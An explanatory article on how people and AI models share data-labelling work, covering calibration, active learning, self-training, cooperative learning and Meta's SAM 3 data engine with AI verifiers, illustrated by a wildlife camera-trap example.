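# How people and AI models share the work of labelling data

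## What a shared labelling pipeline is

Models that sort things into categories mostly learn from examples that people have already sorted. The category attached to an example is its label. Crowdworkers, volunteers and specialists label photographs, medical scans, recordings and text. In a shared labelling pipeline, a model takes over part of that work. It learns from the labels that people give, and its predictions then go back into the pipeline as finished labels, as suggestions that a person can accept or change, or as checks on labels from elsewhere.

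Suppose a conservation group has 10,000 photos from motion-triggered cameras in a wood and wants to know which species is in each. An annotator (anyone who labels data, whether paid, volunteer or expert) opens a photo and enters "badger". Once annotators have labelled 500 photos, the group can train a model on them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those 500 labels as closely as possible, in the hope that its outputs will also be right for the other 9,500 photos. A model label is an output that the group uses without a person deciding the label for that photo.

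To score the model or an annotator, the group compares their labels with reference labels, which it treats as correct. A reference label may come from a mammal specialist or from the majority of five volunteers, and it can be wrong. Even a specialist may misidentify a wet polecat at the edge of a night-time frame, so "92% accurate" means only 92% agreement with the reference labels.

People's time is the expensive part of labelling. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) reports that marking up a speech recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking up its individual sounds can take 400 times as long. Photos are quicker, but at 20 seconds each, the 10,000 photos would still take one person about 56 hours.

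### Confidence and calibration

For each photo a typical classifier outputs one number per species, adding up to 1, and the highest of them serves as its confidence in the label. Users of a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, can also prompt it to state a confidence along with its answer. Either way the number is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

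P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 photos labelled at a confidence of 0.8, then, 80 should be right. No real model meets this exactly, and the usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error. The group takes some photos with reference labels that it kept out of training, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

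ECE = Σ (photos in bin ÷ all photos) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Say it has 500 such photos. The top bin holds 200 with an average confidence of 0.95, and the model labels 170 of them (85%) correctly. The next bin holds 200 with an average confidence of 0.80 and 150 (75%) correct, and the last holds 100 with an average confidence of 0.55 and 55 correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and their weighted sum is 0.06. The formula uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.75) from average confidence (0.81) shows that the model is overconfident by six percentage points.

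A model can be well calibrated but have no skill. If 40% of the photos show deer, a model that labels every photo "deer" with a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help anyone tell which photos show deer.

Temperature scaling is an easy way to correct the confidence of many classifiers. The group divides the model's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out photos, before turning them into probabilities. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains, this raises or lowers the model's overall confidence without changing its accuracy, because the top-scoring species stays the same.

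Some such repair is usually necessary. Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Language models have a similar fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79% across eleven models, with the worst overconfidence on hard questions and some underconfidence on easy ones. Buying the most accurate model does not solve the problem either, because it was not the best calibrated of the 15 models compared in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

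A badly calibrated model can still put items in a useful order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model resolved about 10% of the problems. Even so, a randomly chosen resolved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unresolved one about 71% of the time. A decent ordering is enough for the group to find the 100 photos that most need human review, but accepting every label above 95% confidence without review requires the confidence estimates to be accurate.

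### Active learning and self-training

In active learning, the group uses the model's output to choose which photos annotators label next, rather than having them label photos at random until the money runs out. The common version is pool-based, meaning that all the unlabelled photos are available from the start. The group trains a model on the few labels it has, then runs it over the whole pool and scores each photo by how much a label would help. Annotators label the highest-scoring photos, which move from the pool to the training set, and the group retrains the model and repeats the process. In a variant for data that arrive one item at a time, the software either requests a label for each photo as it arrives or skips it.

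The cycle stops when the budget runs out or the model stops improving. The budget may now have to cover running the language model as well as paying the annotators, according to *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with language models.

The simplest score is uncertainty. If P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to species y for photo x, and ŷ is the species with the highest probability, then uncertainty sampling picks

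x* = argmax [1 − P(ŷ | x)],

in words, the photo whose best guess has the lowest confidence. With only two species that is the photo closest to fifty-fifty. With more species, there are several ways to be uncertain. Take one photo with polecat at 0.50, pine marten at 0.48 and two other species at 0.01 each, and a second with fox at 0.45, badger at 0.20, hare at 0.20 and deer at 0.15. The formula above picks the second photo, since 0.45 is less than 0.50. Margin sampling looks at the gap between the top two species and picks the first photo, where the gap is only 0.02. Entropy, −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), takes in the whole spread and favours the second again, at 1.86 bits against 1.14. None of the three is best everywhere. The margin rule suits a group that mainly wants to stop its model confusing polecats with martens.

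Annotators work in batches, and the 100 most uncertain photos may well show one fox in a burst of near-identical frames, so many systems also require the chosen photos to differ from each other. Photos chosen for being difficult are also not a representative sample of the full 10,000, so neither the species counts nor the model's accuracy among them will hold for the whole set.

Self-training uses the same scores to select the photos with the highest confidence. The group accepts the model's labels for these photos as they stand and retrains the model on the enlarged set. *Self-Training the Neurochaos Learning Algorithm* (2026) describes the most common form, in which every unlabelled item whose confidence exceeds a threshold gets the model's label and joins the training data. The process repeats until no remaining item exceeds the threshold or performance levels off. According to the survey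 *Self-Training* (2022), accepting all 9,500 labels in the first round would just reproduce the initial classifier, because the new model would learn to repeat the old one's answers. The threshold should also be high, since low-confidence labels are more often wrong.

In active learning, people label the photos the model is least confident about, while self-training takes none of their time and trains the model on its own most confident labels. If the confidence score is too low on an easy photo, active learning wastes 20 seconds of an annotator's time, but if it is too high on a photo the model has labelled wrongly, self-training adds that mistake to the training data. Cooperative learning combines the two methods in one loop.

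### Annotators who err, decline and charge

Textbook active learning assumes an ideal human labeller, called the oracle. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists four assumptions: the oracle is never wrong, always answers, is the only labeller, and costs either nothing or the same every time. These assumptions don't hold in volunteer projects, where dozens of people label the photos, skip blurred ones and mix up similar species, and the specialist who could settle a doubtful label charges by the hour.

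Proactive learning, as Donmez and Carbonell named their generalisation, drops all four parts. The system no longer chooses only a photo. It chooses a photo and an annotator together, so as to get the most value from a fixed budget. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, point out that the original work handled the four relaxations one at a time, and they put them into a single problem. Their ranking of the possible pairs uses the utility

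U(x, o) = P(o answers x) × P(o is right about x) × V(x) ÷ C(x, o),

where V is the value of having a label for photo x and C is what annotator o charges for it.

Suppose a volunteer costs 1, the specialist costs 4, and each photo has a value of 1. On a clear picture of a badger, the volunteer answers with probability 0.95 and, when they answer, is right with probability 0.9. Multiplying these and dividing by the cost gives a utility of 0.86. The specialist's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, which give a utility of 0.24, so the volunteer should label the photo. On a blurred picture of a marten, the volunteer's probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.4, for a utility of 0.20. The specialist's are both 0.95, for a slightly higher utility of 0.23.

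Those probabilities are hard to know. Sometimes a contract supplies them, as when a laboratory guarantees its error rate. Otherwise, Wray and Zilberstein, adapting the 2008 method, spend part of the budget on a trial. They group similar items, request labels for the most typical item in each group, and use the responses to estimate how annotators will do on nearby items. They concede that it is a strong assumption that annotators perform similarly on similar items. Another weakness is that the utility assigns zero value to both a wrong label and a missing one, although a wrong label can have negative value in a pipeline that retrains on its labels.

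The formula can also include a model as a labeller. A model always answers and costs almost nothing per photo, so it will win nearly every comparison unless its mistakes carry a penalty.

### Who does what

A shared labelling pipeline has five jobs, most of which either an annotator or a model can do. A labeller decides on a label from scratch. A proposer offers a label for another annotator or model to decide on. If a model makes the proposal and an annotator sees it before deciding, the proposal is called a suggestion. A verifier accepts or rejects a proposed label, and a corrector fixes a rejected one. An auditor measures the overall quality of the labels.

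*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at Meta in which models took over most of these jobs. The SAM 3 model finds and outlines every instance of a named thing in an image, such as every "striped cat". To make its training data, one model proposed phrases for an image and another drew the outlines. People then checked whether each outline was good and fitted the phrase, and after that whether any instance was missing. Images that failed the second check went to people who added, removed or redrew outlines by hand. In the next phase, the team used the accept and reject decisions from the first to train a language model, Llama 3.2, to do both checks, leaving people with the difficult cases. The mature pipeline labelled one of the resulting datasets with no human involvement.

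Auditing and verifying are easy to confuse because both involve a person looking over labels, but an audit needs a random sample and people who have not seen the model's answer. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a system for teaching robots to handle objects, has people concentrate on samples that automatic checks flag or that carry low-confidence AI labels. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it cannot show how many there are in the whole collection, because the samples are not chosen at random and the reviewers see the label they are judging.

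*How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by who makes the final decision. In sequential cooperation, one party assists and the other decides, as when an annotator accepts or changes a model's suggestion. In triage, or routing when the task is labelling, each item goes to one party, which decides alone. In joint cooperation, both parties make a decision, and the final label combines the two.

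### The loop

In the wildlife project, annotators first label 500 photos, and the group uses them to train model 1. Model 1 labels the photos where its confidence is high and suggests labels for the rest, which annotators accept or change. All of these labels go into the training set for model 2, which then does the same for the remaining photos and for next month's. Meta's team retrained SAM 3 six times in the second phase of its project and seven times in the third, and each version drew the outlines for the next round. Xia and colleagues note that when there are no labels to start from, a language model can supply them instead of people.

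When this goes well, each model proposes better labels than the last, and people spend their time on the photos that need their attention. But the labels now depend partly on the model they train. Annotators working without a model also make mistakes, sometimes the same one for years, and a model trained on their labels will copy it, but retraining that model does not change the labels they give afterwards.

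In a shared pipeline, the model's mistakes can affect the training labels in several ways. Suppose the photos from the wood include 200 pine martens, ten of them in the first 500 photos, and annotators labelled those ten correctly. Model 1 labels 80 of the others "polecat" with a confidence above 0.95. These labels go straight into the training set, where mislabelled martens now outnumber correctly labelled ones eight to one. Active learning will not catch these errors, because it sends people only the photos with low confidence. Annotators see some of the remaining martens with "polecat" already suggested on the screen, which may bias their judgement towards that label, an effect called anchoring.

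Then the group scores model 2. If the reference labels came from the same pipeline, some martens in the test set are labelled as polecats, and each time model 2 repeats that error on one of them, it is marked correct. The score can rise while the marten count gets less accurate. To notice this, the group needs a record of where each label came from. *HiFi-UMI* keeps one for every sample, along with the sample's review status and corrections. The group also needs an audit sample of photos drawn at random and labelled by people who do not see the model's labels.

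## Training loops in which people and the model both label

In the wildlife loop, annotators and a model add labels to the same training set. Researchers tested this pattern early on with emotional speech, a field where labels were scarce. Two popular collections of emotional recordings held about an hour each, while collections for speech recognition held hundreds of hours. Other groups had already combined active learning with self-training to recognise handwritten digits and classify text. Zhang, Coutinho and colleagues (2014) set out the combination as a routine in *Cooperative Learning and its Application to Emotion Recognition from Speech*, and compared it with active learning alone and self-training alone.

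### People first, then the model

The routine starts with a few hundred labelled recordings, a model trained on them and a large pool of unlabelled recordings. Each round has four steps:

1. The model labels everything in the pool, and the software ranks the recordings by confidence.
2. People label a batch from the middle of the ranking or, in some experiments, from the bottom.
3. The researchers retrain the model with the new human labels and run it again over the rest of the pool.
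4. The recordings with the highest confidence join the training set with the model's labels, and the next round begins.

Even the model's most confident labels include some mistakes, which accumulate from round to round. People label first in each round, so the model trains on their new labels before labelling its own batch. In the wildlife project, a few new "pine marten" labels might stop the model from confidently labelling the next 80 martens as polecats. If the model went first, those 80 wrong labels would already be in the training set.

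Human labels also counter a drift in self-training towards common classes. The model's most confident labels mostly belong to classes with plenty of training examples, so adding them makes the model better at the common classes and worse at the rare ones. In the wood example, deer would increasingly outnumber martens in the training set. Active learning counters this by sending people few deer, because the model is already confident about most of them. The researchers also duplicated training examples from the smaller class, so their experiments don't show how much the human labels helped on their own.

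Taking items from the middle of the ranking is unusual. Ordinary active learning takes the ones with the lowest confidence, but Zhang and colleagues mostly picked

x* = argmin |C(x) − C_mid|,

where C(x) is the confidence for recording x and C_mid is the confidence of the recording halfway down the ranking. C_mid changes from round to round as recordings leave the pool. The lowest-confidence items may be instructive, but they may also just be bad data. In speech, they include distorted recordings and voices so ambiguous that listeners disagree about the emotion. In the wood, they would include fogged lenses and the tip of a tail. A human label for such an item is often little better than a guess, and training on guesses can make the model worse.

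### What the speech experiments found

For the larger of the two collections, 51 German-speaking children aged 10 to 13 gave orders to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They believed it was responding to them, but it was following a fixed script and sometimes disobeyed, which made some of the children cross. Five linguistics students labelled the emotion in each clip, and the majority vote determined the final label. The model had to separate negative emotions from everything else. The pool held 9,959 clips from one school, and the test set held 8,257 from another.

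In the smaller collection, seven people read words from a card during a roller-coaster ride, and the model had to tell high stress from low. Five of the speakers supplied the pool of 2,529 words, and the other two supplied the test set.

Each round on the Aibo clips added 200 human labels and 500 from the model. Each round on the roller-coaster words added 50 human labels and 125 from the model. The human labels were already in the collections, so no annotator took part in the rounds, and the software revealed each label as if someone had just entered it. The experiments therefore measure the number of labels saved rather than the hours, and assume that a clip from the middle of the ranking takes no longer to label than any other.

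The researchers ran each experiment 20 times. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy with every label | Best accuracy with cooperative learning | Human labels saved by active learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aibo, 200 starting labels | 60.9% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 55% |
| Aibo, 500 starting labels | 62.6% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 50% |
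| Aibo, 200 starting labels, more acoustic measurements | 64.4% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 70% |
| Roller coaster, 100 starting labels | 58.6% | 64.6% | 64.9% | 65% |

Cooperative learning used about 75% fewer human labels than training on the fully labelled data, and scored either within half a point of it or slightly higher. On the Aibo clips, it used at most 2,400 human labels beyond the starting set and up to 6,000 labels from the model.

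Most of the reduction in human labelling came from active learning, which selects the clips for people to label. Active learning alone reached a similar accuracy with 50% to 70% fewer labels, so people had to label 30% to 50% of the pool. Adding the model's own labels reduced that share to about 25%. Even with every label, the model was right only about two-thirds of the time when choosing between two options.

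Choosing medium confidence did best on the Aibo clips, but choosing the lowest confidence did better on the roller-coaster words, and the researchers call the question open. The difference may have to do with how the data was labelled. Listeners judged the Aibo clips by ear, whereas the stress labels were based on when and where in the ride each word was spoken. An ambiguous voice could not make the stress labels less reliable, so avoiding such voices may have helped less.

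### Co-training

Zhang and colleagues also tested co-training, a method related to self-training that uses two models. Each model uses a different set of measurements of the same item, called a view, and its most confident labels become training data for the other model. One view described the shape of the sound's spectrum, and the other included measurements such as pitch and energy. Each model picked 250 clips per round.

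The method rests on three assumptions. Each view must contain enough information to classify an item on its own. The correct answers from the two views must nearly always agree. And the views must be independent once the class is known:

P(view 1, view 2 | class) = P(view 1 | class) × P(view 2 | class).

Independence matters because the two models are supposed to make different mistakes. If one model mislabels a clip because of an oddity in its view, the other has a fair chance of labelling similar clips correctly, but neither can correct the other when the same oddity misleads both. The researchers concede that the two views may not have been independent, since a change in the voice that alters its pitch or energy also alters the spectrum.

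Without further human labels, co-training improved on the starting model in all four experiments, while self-training helped in only two. But after a certain number of rounds, co-training's accuracy began to fall. The researchers, citing earlier work, attribute the decline to the models exchanging mislabelled clips. A confident mistake by one model becomes training data for the other, which may then make the same mistake on similar clips and pass those back. If the models are confident of different answers, the same clip can enter the training set twice with contradictory labels.

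The best method in all four experiments combined co-training with ordinary active learning. People labelled a new batch of clips before each exchange between the models. Using two views instead of one to choose clips for people did not improve the results.

### Later versions

The 2014 method measured confidence by the distance between a recording and the boundary separating two classes, so it did not work for scores on a continuous scale. *A Generic Human–Machine Annotation Framework Based on Dynamic Cooperative Learning* (Zhang, Michi and colleagues, 2020) used dropout instead. The software runs an item through the model several times, each time with a random part of the network switched off. It treats widely varying outputs as low confidence and sends those items to people. The system also stops collecting opinions on an item once the annotators agree, which leaves them more time for ambiguous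 items.

The researchers tested this on ratings of the rhythm and intonation of non-native English speakers. Compared with labelling items at random, the new method needed 74% fewer human annotations and gave a Spearman correlation with the reference ratings of .424 rather than .413. This measure compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relationship. The gain in quality is tiny, and neither model was very good, so almost all the benefit comes from needing fewer annotations. The 74% counts annotations rather than items, so some of the reduction may come from asking fewer people about each item.

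Both papers leave open the question of when to stop labelling, because a group that has labelled only a quarter of its data cannot know what accuracy it would get by labelling everything. Wagner, Baur and colleagues (2018) leave that decision to the annotator in *Show me what you've learned*. Their open-source tool, NOVA, is for labelling gestures, facial expressions and other social behaviour in long video and audio recordings. An annotator labels part of a recording, trains a model on that part and has it label the rest. The tool marks low-confidence segments with a red pattern. The annotator corrects those segments, retrains the model and repeats this until the recording is finished.

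An annotator who hands labelling over to the model too early has to correct many poor labels, while one who waits too long spends hours on work the model could have done. Wagner and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the right moment, because it depends on how varied the data are, how many people and classes they include and how hard the task is. With NOVA, annotators can try the model at any time and undo the result if they don't like it. In a realistic task, the team found the approach reduced manual work "by a factor of 5/8", which could mean a saving of either five-eighths or three-eighths.

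NOVA's users start from the model's labels and correct them, whereas human labels in the speech experiments did not depend on the model's answer for the clip. Correcting labels is quicker, but it exposes users to anchoring, and they can easily let a confident mistake without a red mark into the next training set.

### People as verifiers: the SAM 3 data engine

In Meta's pipeline for SAM 3, which the company calls a data engine, people at first checked both the quality of each outline and whether any instances were missing. Each person did only one of these checks. To make manual corrections, people clicked on the missing objects, and an older model, SAM 1, turned the clicks into outlines.

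Carion and colleagues count the output in pairs of an image and a phrase:

| Phase | Who checked the labels | What the phase added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 1.2 million images, 4.3 million pairs |
| 2 | AI verifiers and people, with people concentrating on difficult cases | 2.4 million images, 122.2 million pairs |
| 3 | Mainly AI verifiers, with people making corrections | 1.6 million images, 19.5 million pairs |
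| 3, synthetic dataset | AI verifiers only | 39.4 million images, 1.7 billion pairs |
| 4 | People | 52,500 videos, 134,300 video–phrase pairs |

The jump in the second phase was smaller than it looks, because most of the pairs needed no outlines. Of the pairs from the first three phases, excluding the synthetic set, 88.5% are negatives, in which the phrase names something that is not in the image. Negatives are still useful, because a model trained to find cats only in images that contain them tends to outline something whenever the prompt is "cat", even if there is no cat.

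The AI verifiers are versions of Llama 3.2 that answer multiple-choice questions. For the first check, the model receives the phrase, the image with one outline drawn on it, and a short version of the human verifiers' guidelines, and picks one of five ratings. For the second, it receives the image with boxes around all the accepted objects and picks one of six answers about whether any objects are missing. Meta first trained a common model on more than 200 million examples from the checking and correction work. For instance, every outline that a corrector added by hand served as an example of a good outline. Meta then trained a separate verifier for each check, using a total of about 10 million high-quality human decisions.

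To compare the AI verifiers with people, the team took items that several people had checked, set aside one person's answer and used the majority answer of the others as the reference label. On outline quality, the person's answer matched the reference label 75% of the time and the AI verifier's matched it 77.7% of the time. On missing instances, the figures were 81.8% and 81.1%. These scores measure agreement with other annotators, and a model trained on millions of decisions by such annotators should be good at predicting the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

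The verifiers caught errors that SAM 3 made on its own. Without them, a version of SAM 3 scored 54.0 out of 100 on Meta's main test. Using the completeness verifier to decide whether the object was in the image raised the score to 61.2, and also discarding outlines that the other verifier rejected raised it to 62.3. The estimated human score was 72.8. A model trained to judge outlines can improve the output of a model that draws them because judging is the easier task.

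In the third phase the team extended the data engine to 15 kinds of source material, such as artworks, driving scenes and underwater photos. Without further training, the AI verifier for outline quality was typically as accurate as people in a new domain. The completeness verifier usually did worse than people until it had trained on a few thousand human labels from that domain. This is probably because the quality verifier only assesses objects that already have outlines, whereas the completeness verifier must recognise objects that the drawing model missed. If neither model can recognise an object, the verifier will not flag it as missing.

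The model's share of the work did not grow in every phase. For video, people checked everything, and the team directed them to crowded clips and clips where the model lost track of objects.

### Where the doubled speed came from

Meta reports that AI verifiers roughly doubled the data engine's throughput. The figure comes from a test on fine-grained food and drink terms, such as "kefir" and "pastille", using versions of SAM 3 and the AI verifiers that had no training in that domain. The team processed the same image–phrase pairs in four ways and recorded the human time per pair:

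| Set-up | Object present | Object absent | Average, with 88.5% absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outline everything themselves | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| People start from SAM 3's outlines | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People do the two checks, then correct | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| AI verifiers do the two checks, people correct | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

Giving people the model's outlines saved only four seconds. Splitting the job into two quick checks and a correction stage, all still done by people, saved another 36 seconds. AI verifiers then cut the time from 50 seconds to 23, which is the doubling in speed that Meta reports.

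Most of this last saving came from phrases with nothing to outline, where the time fell from 30 seconds to 6. When the object was present, the time fell only from 207 seconds to 152. If half the phrases in a dataset matched something, the average would fall from 118.5 seconds to 79, so throughput would rise by half instead of doubling. The choice of food terms also matters, because annotators had to look up unfamiliar words before they could mark something as absent. Nearly all the wildlife group's photos need a species name, so it will probably see a smaller gain than Meta did, unless moving grass triggers its cameras so often that most photos contain no animal.

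Carion and colleagues conclude that all four methods give labels of similar quality. They infer this from the accuracy of the AI verifiers, which is weaker evidence than a blind comparison of the finished labels would be.

In video, annotators who checked and corrected SAM 3's proposals took 3,221 seconds per video–phrase pair, about 40% longer than the 2,307 seconds taken by those who started from scratch. But they also found 9% more objects, because the proposals drew their attention to places where an object might be. Both results count only phrases that matched something in the video, so they exclude phrases with no match, which were quick to label and dominated the image test.

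### Labels with no people

Models drew and checked all 1.4 billion outlines in the third phase's synthetic dataset. The method resembles self-training, but it filters labels with a second model trained on human judgements rather than with a confidence threshold.

The team used the same food images to test how much that second model helped. It kept the food data out of all earlier training, then trained SAM 3 on three versions of the food labels: raw outlines, outlines that had passed the AI verifiers, and outlines that people had checked and corrected. The raw outlines, as in ordinary self-training, helped a little. The AI-checked outlines helped much more and, with enough data, worked about as well as the human-checked ones. They only caught up when the training mix was half food images and half high-quality general data. With food images alone, all three versions did worse, and the gap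 between AI-checked and human-checked labels was wider. The team attributes the wider gap mainly to objects that the AI-checked set had missed.

The method removed people from the new domain but still depended on their earlier work. The AI verifiers learned from human decisions in other domains, and half of the training mix came from the part of the pipeline that involved people.

Other results suggest that the data with human involvement improved the model more per label. A smaller version of SAM 3, trained only on existing public datasets, scored 23.7 on the main test. Adding the synthetic dataset raised the score to 32.8. Adding the dataset with human involvement instead raised it to 45.5, although that dataset has less than a tenth as many pairs. Using both gave 47.4. However, the synthetic dataset also draws on a narrower range of images, so human checking isn't the only difference between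 the two.

### How Meta labelled its test set

If the same pipeline labelled the test set, SAM 3 would score better by repeating the pipeline's mistakes. For its main test, SA-Co/Gold, Meta had three annotators independently outline the objects matching each phrase, without seeing any output from SAM 3. They used SAM 1, an earlier model in the same family, to turn their clicks into outlines, so it may have influenced the exact edges. One human decision determined the label for each hard negative, an absent phrase chosen because it is easy to confuse with something in the image.

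The three annotators often disagreed about where an object ends, how many objects there are or whether the phrase applies at all. The team got a score of 55.5 out of 100 when it compared one annotator with another picked at random, and 76.2 when it compared the two who agreed best on each item. Meta scores SAM 3 against whichever of the three annotators it matches most closely. On the full test, SAM 3 gets 54.1, which is 74% of Meta's estimate for people under a similar rule.

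The other test sets are less independent. SA-Co/Bronze, for example, combines existing datasets, and SAM 2 produced the reference outlines where those datasets had only boxes around the objects. SA-Co/Gold is a good test of the model, but it doesn't show what proportion of the 1.4 billion synthetic outlines are wrong, because it is not an audit sample of the training data.

### Starting from a pretrained model

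The speech models of 2014 started with between 100 and 500 labelled clips and no other training, whereas Meta's engine started with models pretrained on other large collections of images and text. These models could propose phrases and outlines before anyone at Meta had labelled an image for the project, so people could begin by checking these proposals. Their decisions then also served as training data for the AI verifiers. In cooperative learning, the only check on the model's labels was the model's own confidence.

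Small groups can now run a similar loop. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ScreenAnnotator, an open-source tool tested on flowcharts and phone screenshots in rounds of five images. Two pretrained models propose boxes and descriptions, a person corrects them, and a verifier flags boxes that may be wrong for a second look. All the models then retrain. The team had no human quality labels to train the verifier on, so it made bad examples by moving correct boxes out of place or giving them the wrong category.

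For the first five rounds of flowcharts, the box-drawing model's confidence stayed below the tool's threshold of 0.7, and people had to do all the labelling. After that, the share of its proposals that people accepted unchanged rose to nearly 100%. On the screenshots, the share rose from zero to 77% over 20 rounds, but people still had to supply 40.6% of the annotations because the model had missed them or got them wrong. The acceptance rate can be high even when the model misses many labels, so Meta checks for missing labels separately. The rate can also rise because reviewers have become less careful. The time per image fell as well, though people get faster with practice whether or not the model improves.

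### Does choosing uncertain items still help?

In 2014, careful selection accounted for most of the labels saved. It may save fewer with a pretrained model, because the model has already learned much of what the extra labels would have taught it.

Active learning still has a small benefit for classifying images. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared it with two other ways to get more out of a few labels: pretraining, and augmentation, which adds altered copies of the labelled images. On its own, active learning improved on random selection by 1% to 4%, while the other methods improved results by up to 60%. When the researchers added active learning to the best combination of the two, some methods based on uncertainty, such as margin sampling, still beat random selection by a small but statistically significant amount.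 Methods that selected images only for variety did not do so consistently. Active learning also required training the model 20 to 60 times, once after every 500 labels. Werner and colleagues recommend it only to groups that need the last few percentage points.

*Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) is more positive, reporting consistent improvements from confidence-based selection both for models trained from scratch and for DINOv2, an image model pretrained by Meta. The selection method can matter too. In one comparison with DINOv2 in *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026), accuracy after 19 rounds ranged from 79.7% to 85.4% depending on how the researchers chose the images.

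The results for language models are worse. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026), Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. With 100 labelled sentences at a time, active learning beat random selection in only 7 of 54 comparisons, and by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Results with 500 were similar. The researchers then trained models on 100 random sets of sentences to see what made a set useful. The uncertainty and variety of the sentences together explained at most 15% of the differences in performance with sets of 100, and the order in which the model received the sentences mattered more than the choice of sentences.

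Flores and colleagues also found that the models learned most from sentences they could already translate fairly well, whereas active learning tended to avoid the easiest ones. This fits with the Aibo results, where medium confidence worked well. However, the translation study sorted sentences by how well the model actually translated them, which a group with unlabelled data cannot measure.

Active learning did no better when the labels were preferences between two chatbot answers. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random pairs of answers with pairs chosen partly by the model's uncertainty about the prompt. Active selection brought negligible gains, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, by preventing the severe damage to general abilities that occurred in some harmlessness training runs with random pairs. The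 study tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied the labels instead of people.

Whether active learning appears to work also depends on the kind of random selection it is compared with. For *nnActive* (2025), Lüth, Traub and colleagues trained more than 7,500 models to outline organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. Every active-learning method beat plain random selection, but much of a scan is background, so random patches often contain nothing of interest. When the researchers ensured that a fixed share of the random patches contained an organ or tumour, no active-learning method reliably beat random selection. These models were not pretrained, but the same problem would arise in the wood if most photos showed only leaves. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) presents a later method, built on the same software, that aims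 to beat this adjusted random selection.

Poor confidence estimates may explain some of the failures. In *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), models that predict the energy of materials did at least as well when trained on random examples as on the ones they were most uncertain about. The title suggests this may be because the models' uncertainty is badly calibrated for materials unlike those in their training data, and those unfamiliar materials are the ones active learning is supposed to find.

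A group can't easily find out which method suits its own data, because comparing two methods means labelling a separate set of items for each, which uses up the labels that active learning was meant to save. For a group that has a pretrained model and can label only a few hundred items, random selection with some provision for rare classes is a sensible default. Uncertainty sampling is more worth trying for image classification, where the evidence for it is better and retraining often takes little compute.

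Meta looked for errors more directly. For a photo of a Siamese cat, its software proposes related phrases such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua" and keeps those for which the current version of SAM 3 wrongly outlines the Siamese. The model may be confident about these outlines, so uncertainty sampling could easily miss them. Training with 30 such phrases per image instead of none raised the score on the main test from 28.3 to 43.0. However, the model trained with these phrases also had more labels to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether 30 randomly chosen phrases for things not in the image would have worked as well.

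## Rules for sending an item to a person or to the model

Active learning sends people the photos that should teach the model most. But the wildlife group also needs a correct species for each of its 10,000 photos, so it uses routing to choose whether a person's label or the model's is final for each one. A photo of a blurred marten may be worth an annotator's time even if the model learns nothing from the answer. The model may also have already labelled a photo correctly, even if it would learn a lot from a person's label.

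### When a human label is worth its price

Let p_M be the probability that the model's label for a photo is right and p_H the probability that an annotator's would be. A wrong label costs V and a human label costs c. If the group keeps the model label, its expected cost is V × (1 − p_M). If it asks the annotator, the expected cost is c + V × (1 − p_H). Asking is therefore cheaper when

V × (p_H − p_M) > c, or equivalently p_H − p_M > c ÷ V.

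If a wrong label costs $2 and a human label costs $0.30, the human label is worth buying only if the annotator is at least 15 percentage points more accurate than the model. On a clear photo of a badger, where the model is right 97% of the time and a volunteer 99%, the volunteer's answer saves an average of $0.04. On a blurred photo of a marten, where the figures are 55% and 75%, it saves $0.40, so the group should ask the volunteer. A specialist who is right 95% of the time would save $0.80 but charges $1.20. If the survey is mainly about martens and a mistake costs $10, the specialist is the best choice, with a net benefit of $2.80 compared with $1.70 for the volunteer.

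Few groups know what a mistake costs them. A group with a fixed budget does not need that figure if every mistake matters equally and every human label costs the same. It can rank its photos by expected gain and send the top ones to people until the money runs out. It still has to estimate p_M and p_H for each photo.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest approach assumes that people are equally accurate on every item. If volunteers are right 95% of the time, the 15-point rule sends them every photo on which the model's chance of being right is below 80%. The rule uses the model's confidence to estimate that chance, so poor calibration leads to bad decisions. If the model is overconfident by ten points, it is right on only 78% of the photos with a confidence of 88%, but the rule still leaves them with the model. Methods such as PAC labelling and HyPAC choose the threshold to guarantee a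 maximum error rate.

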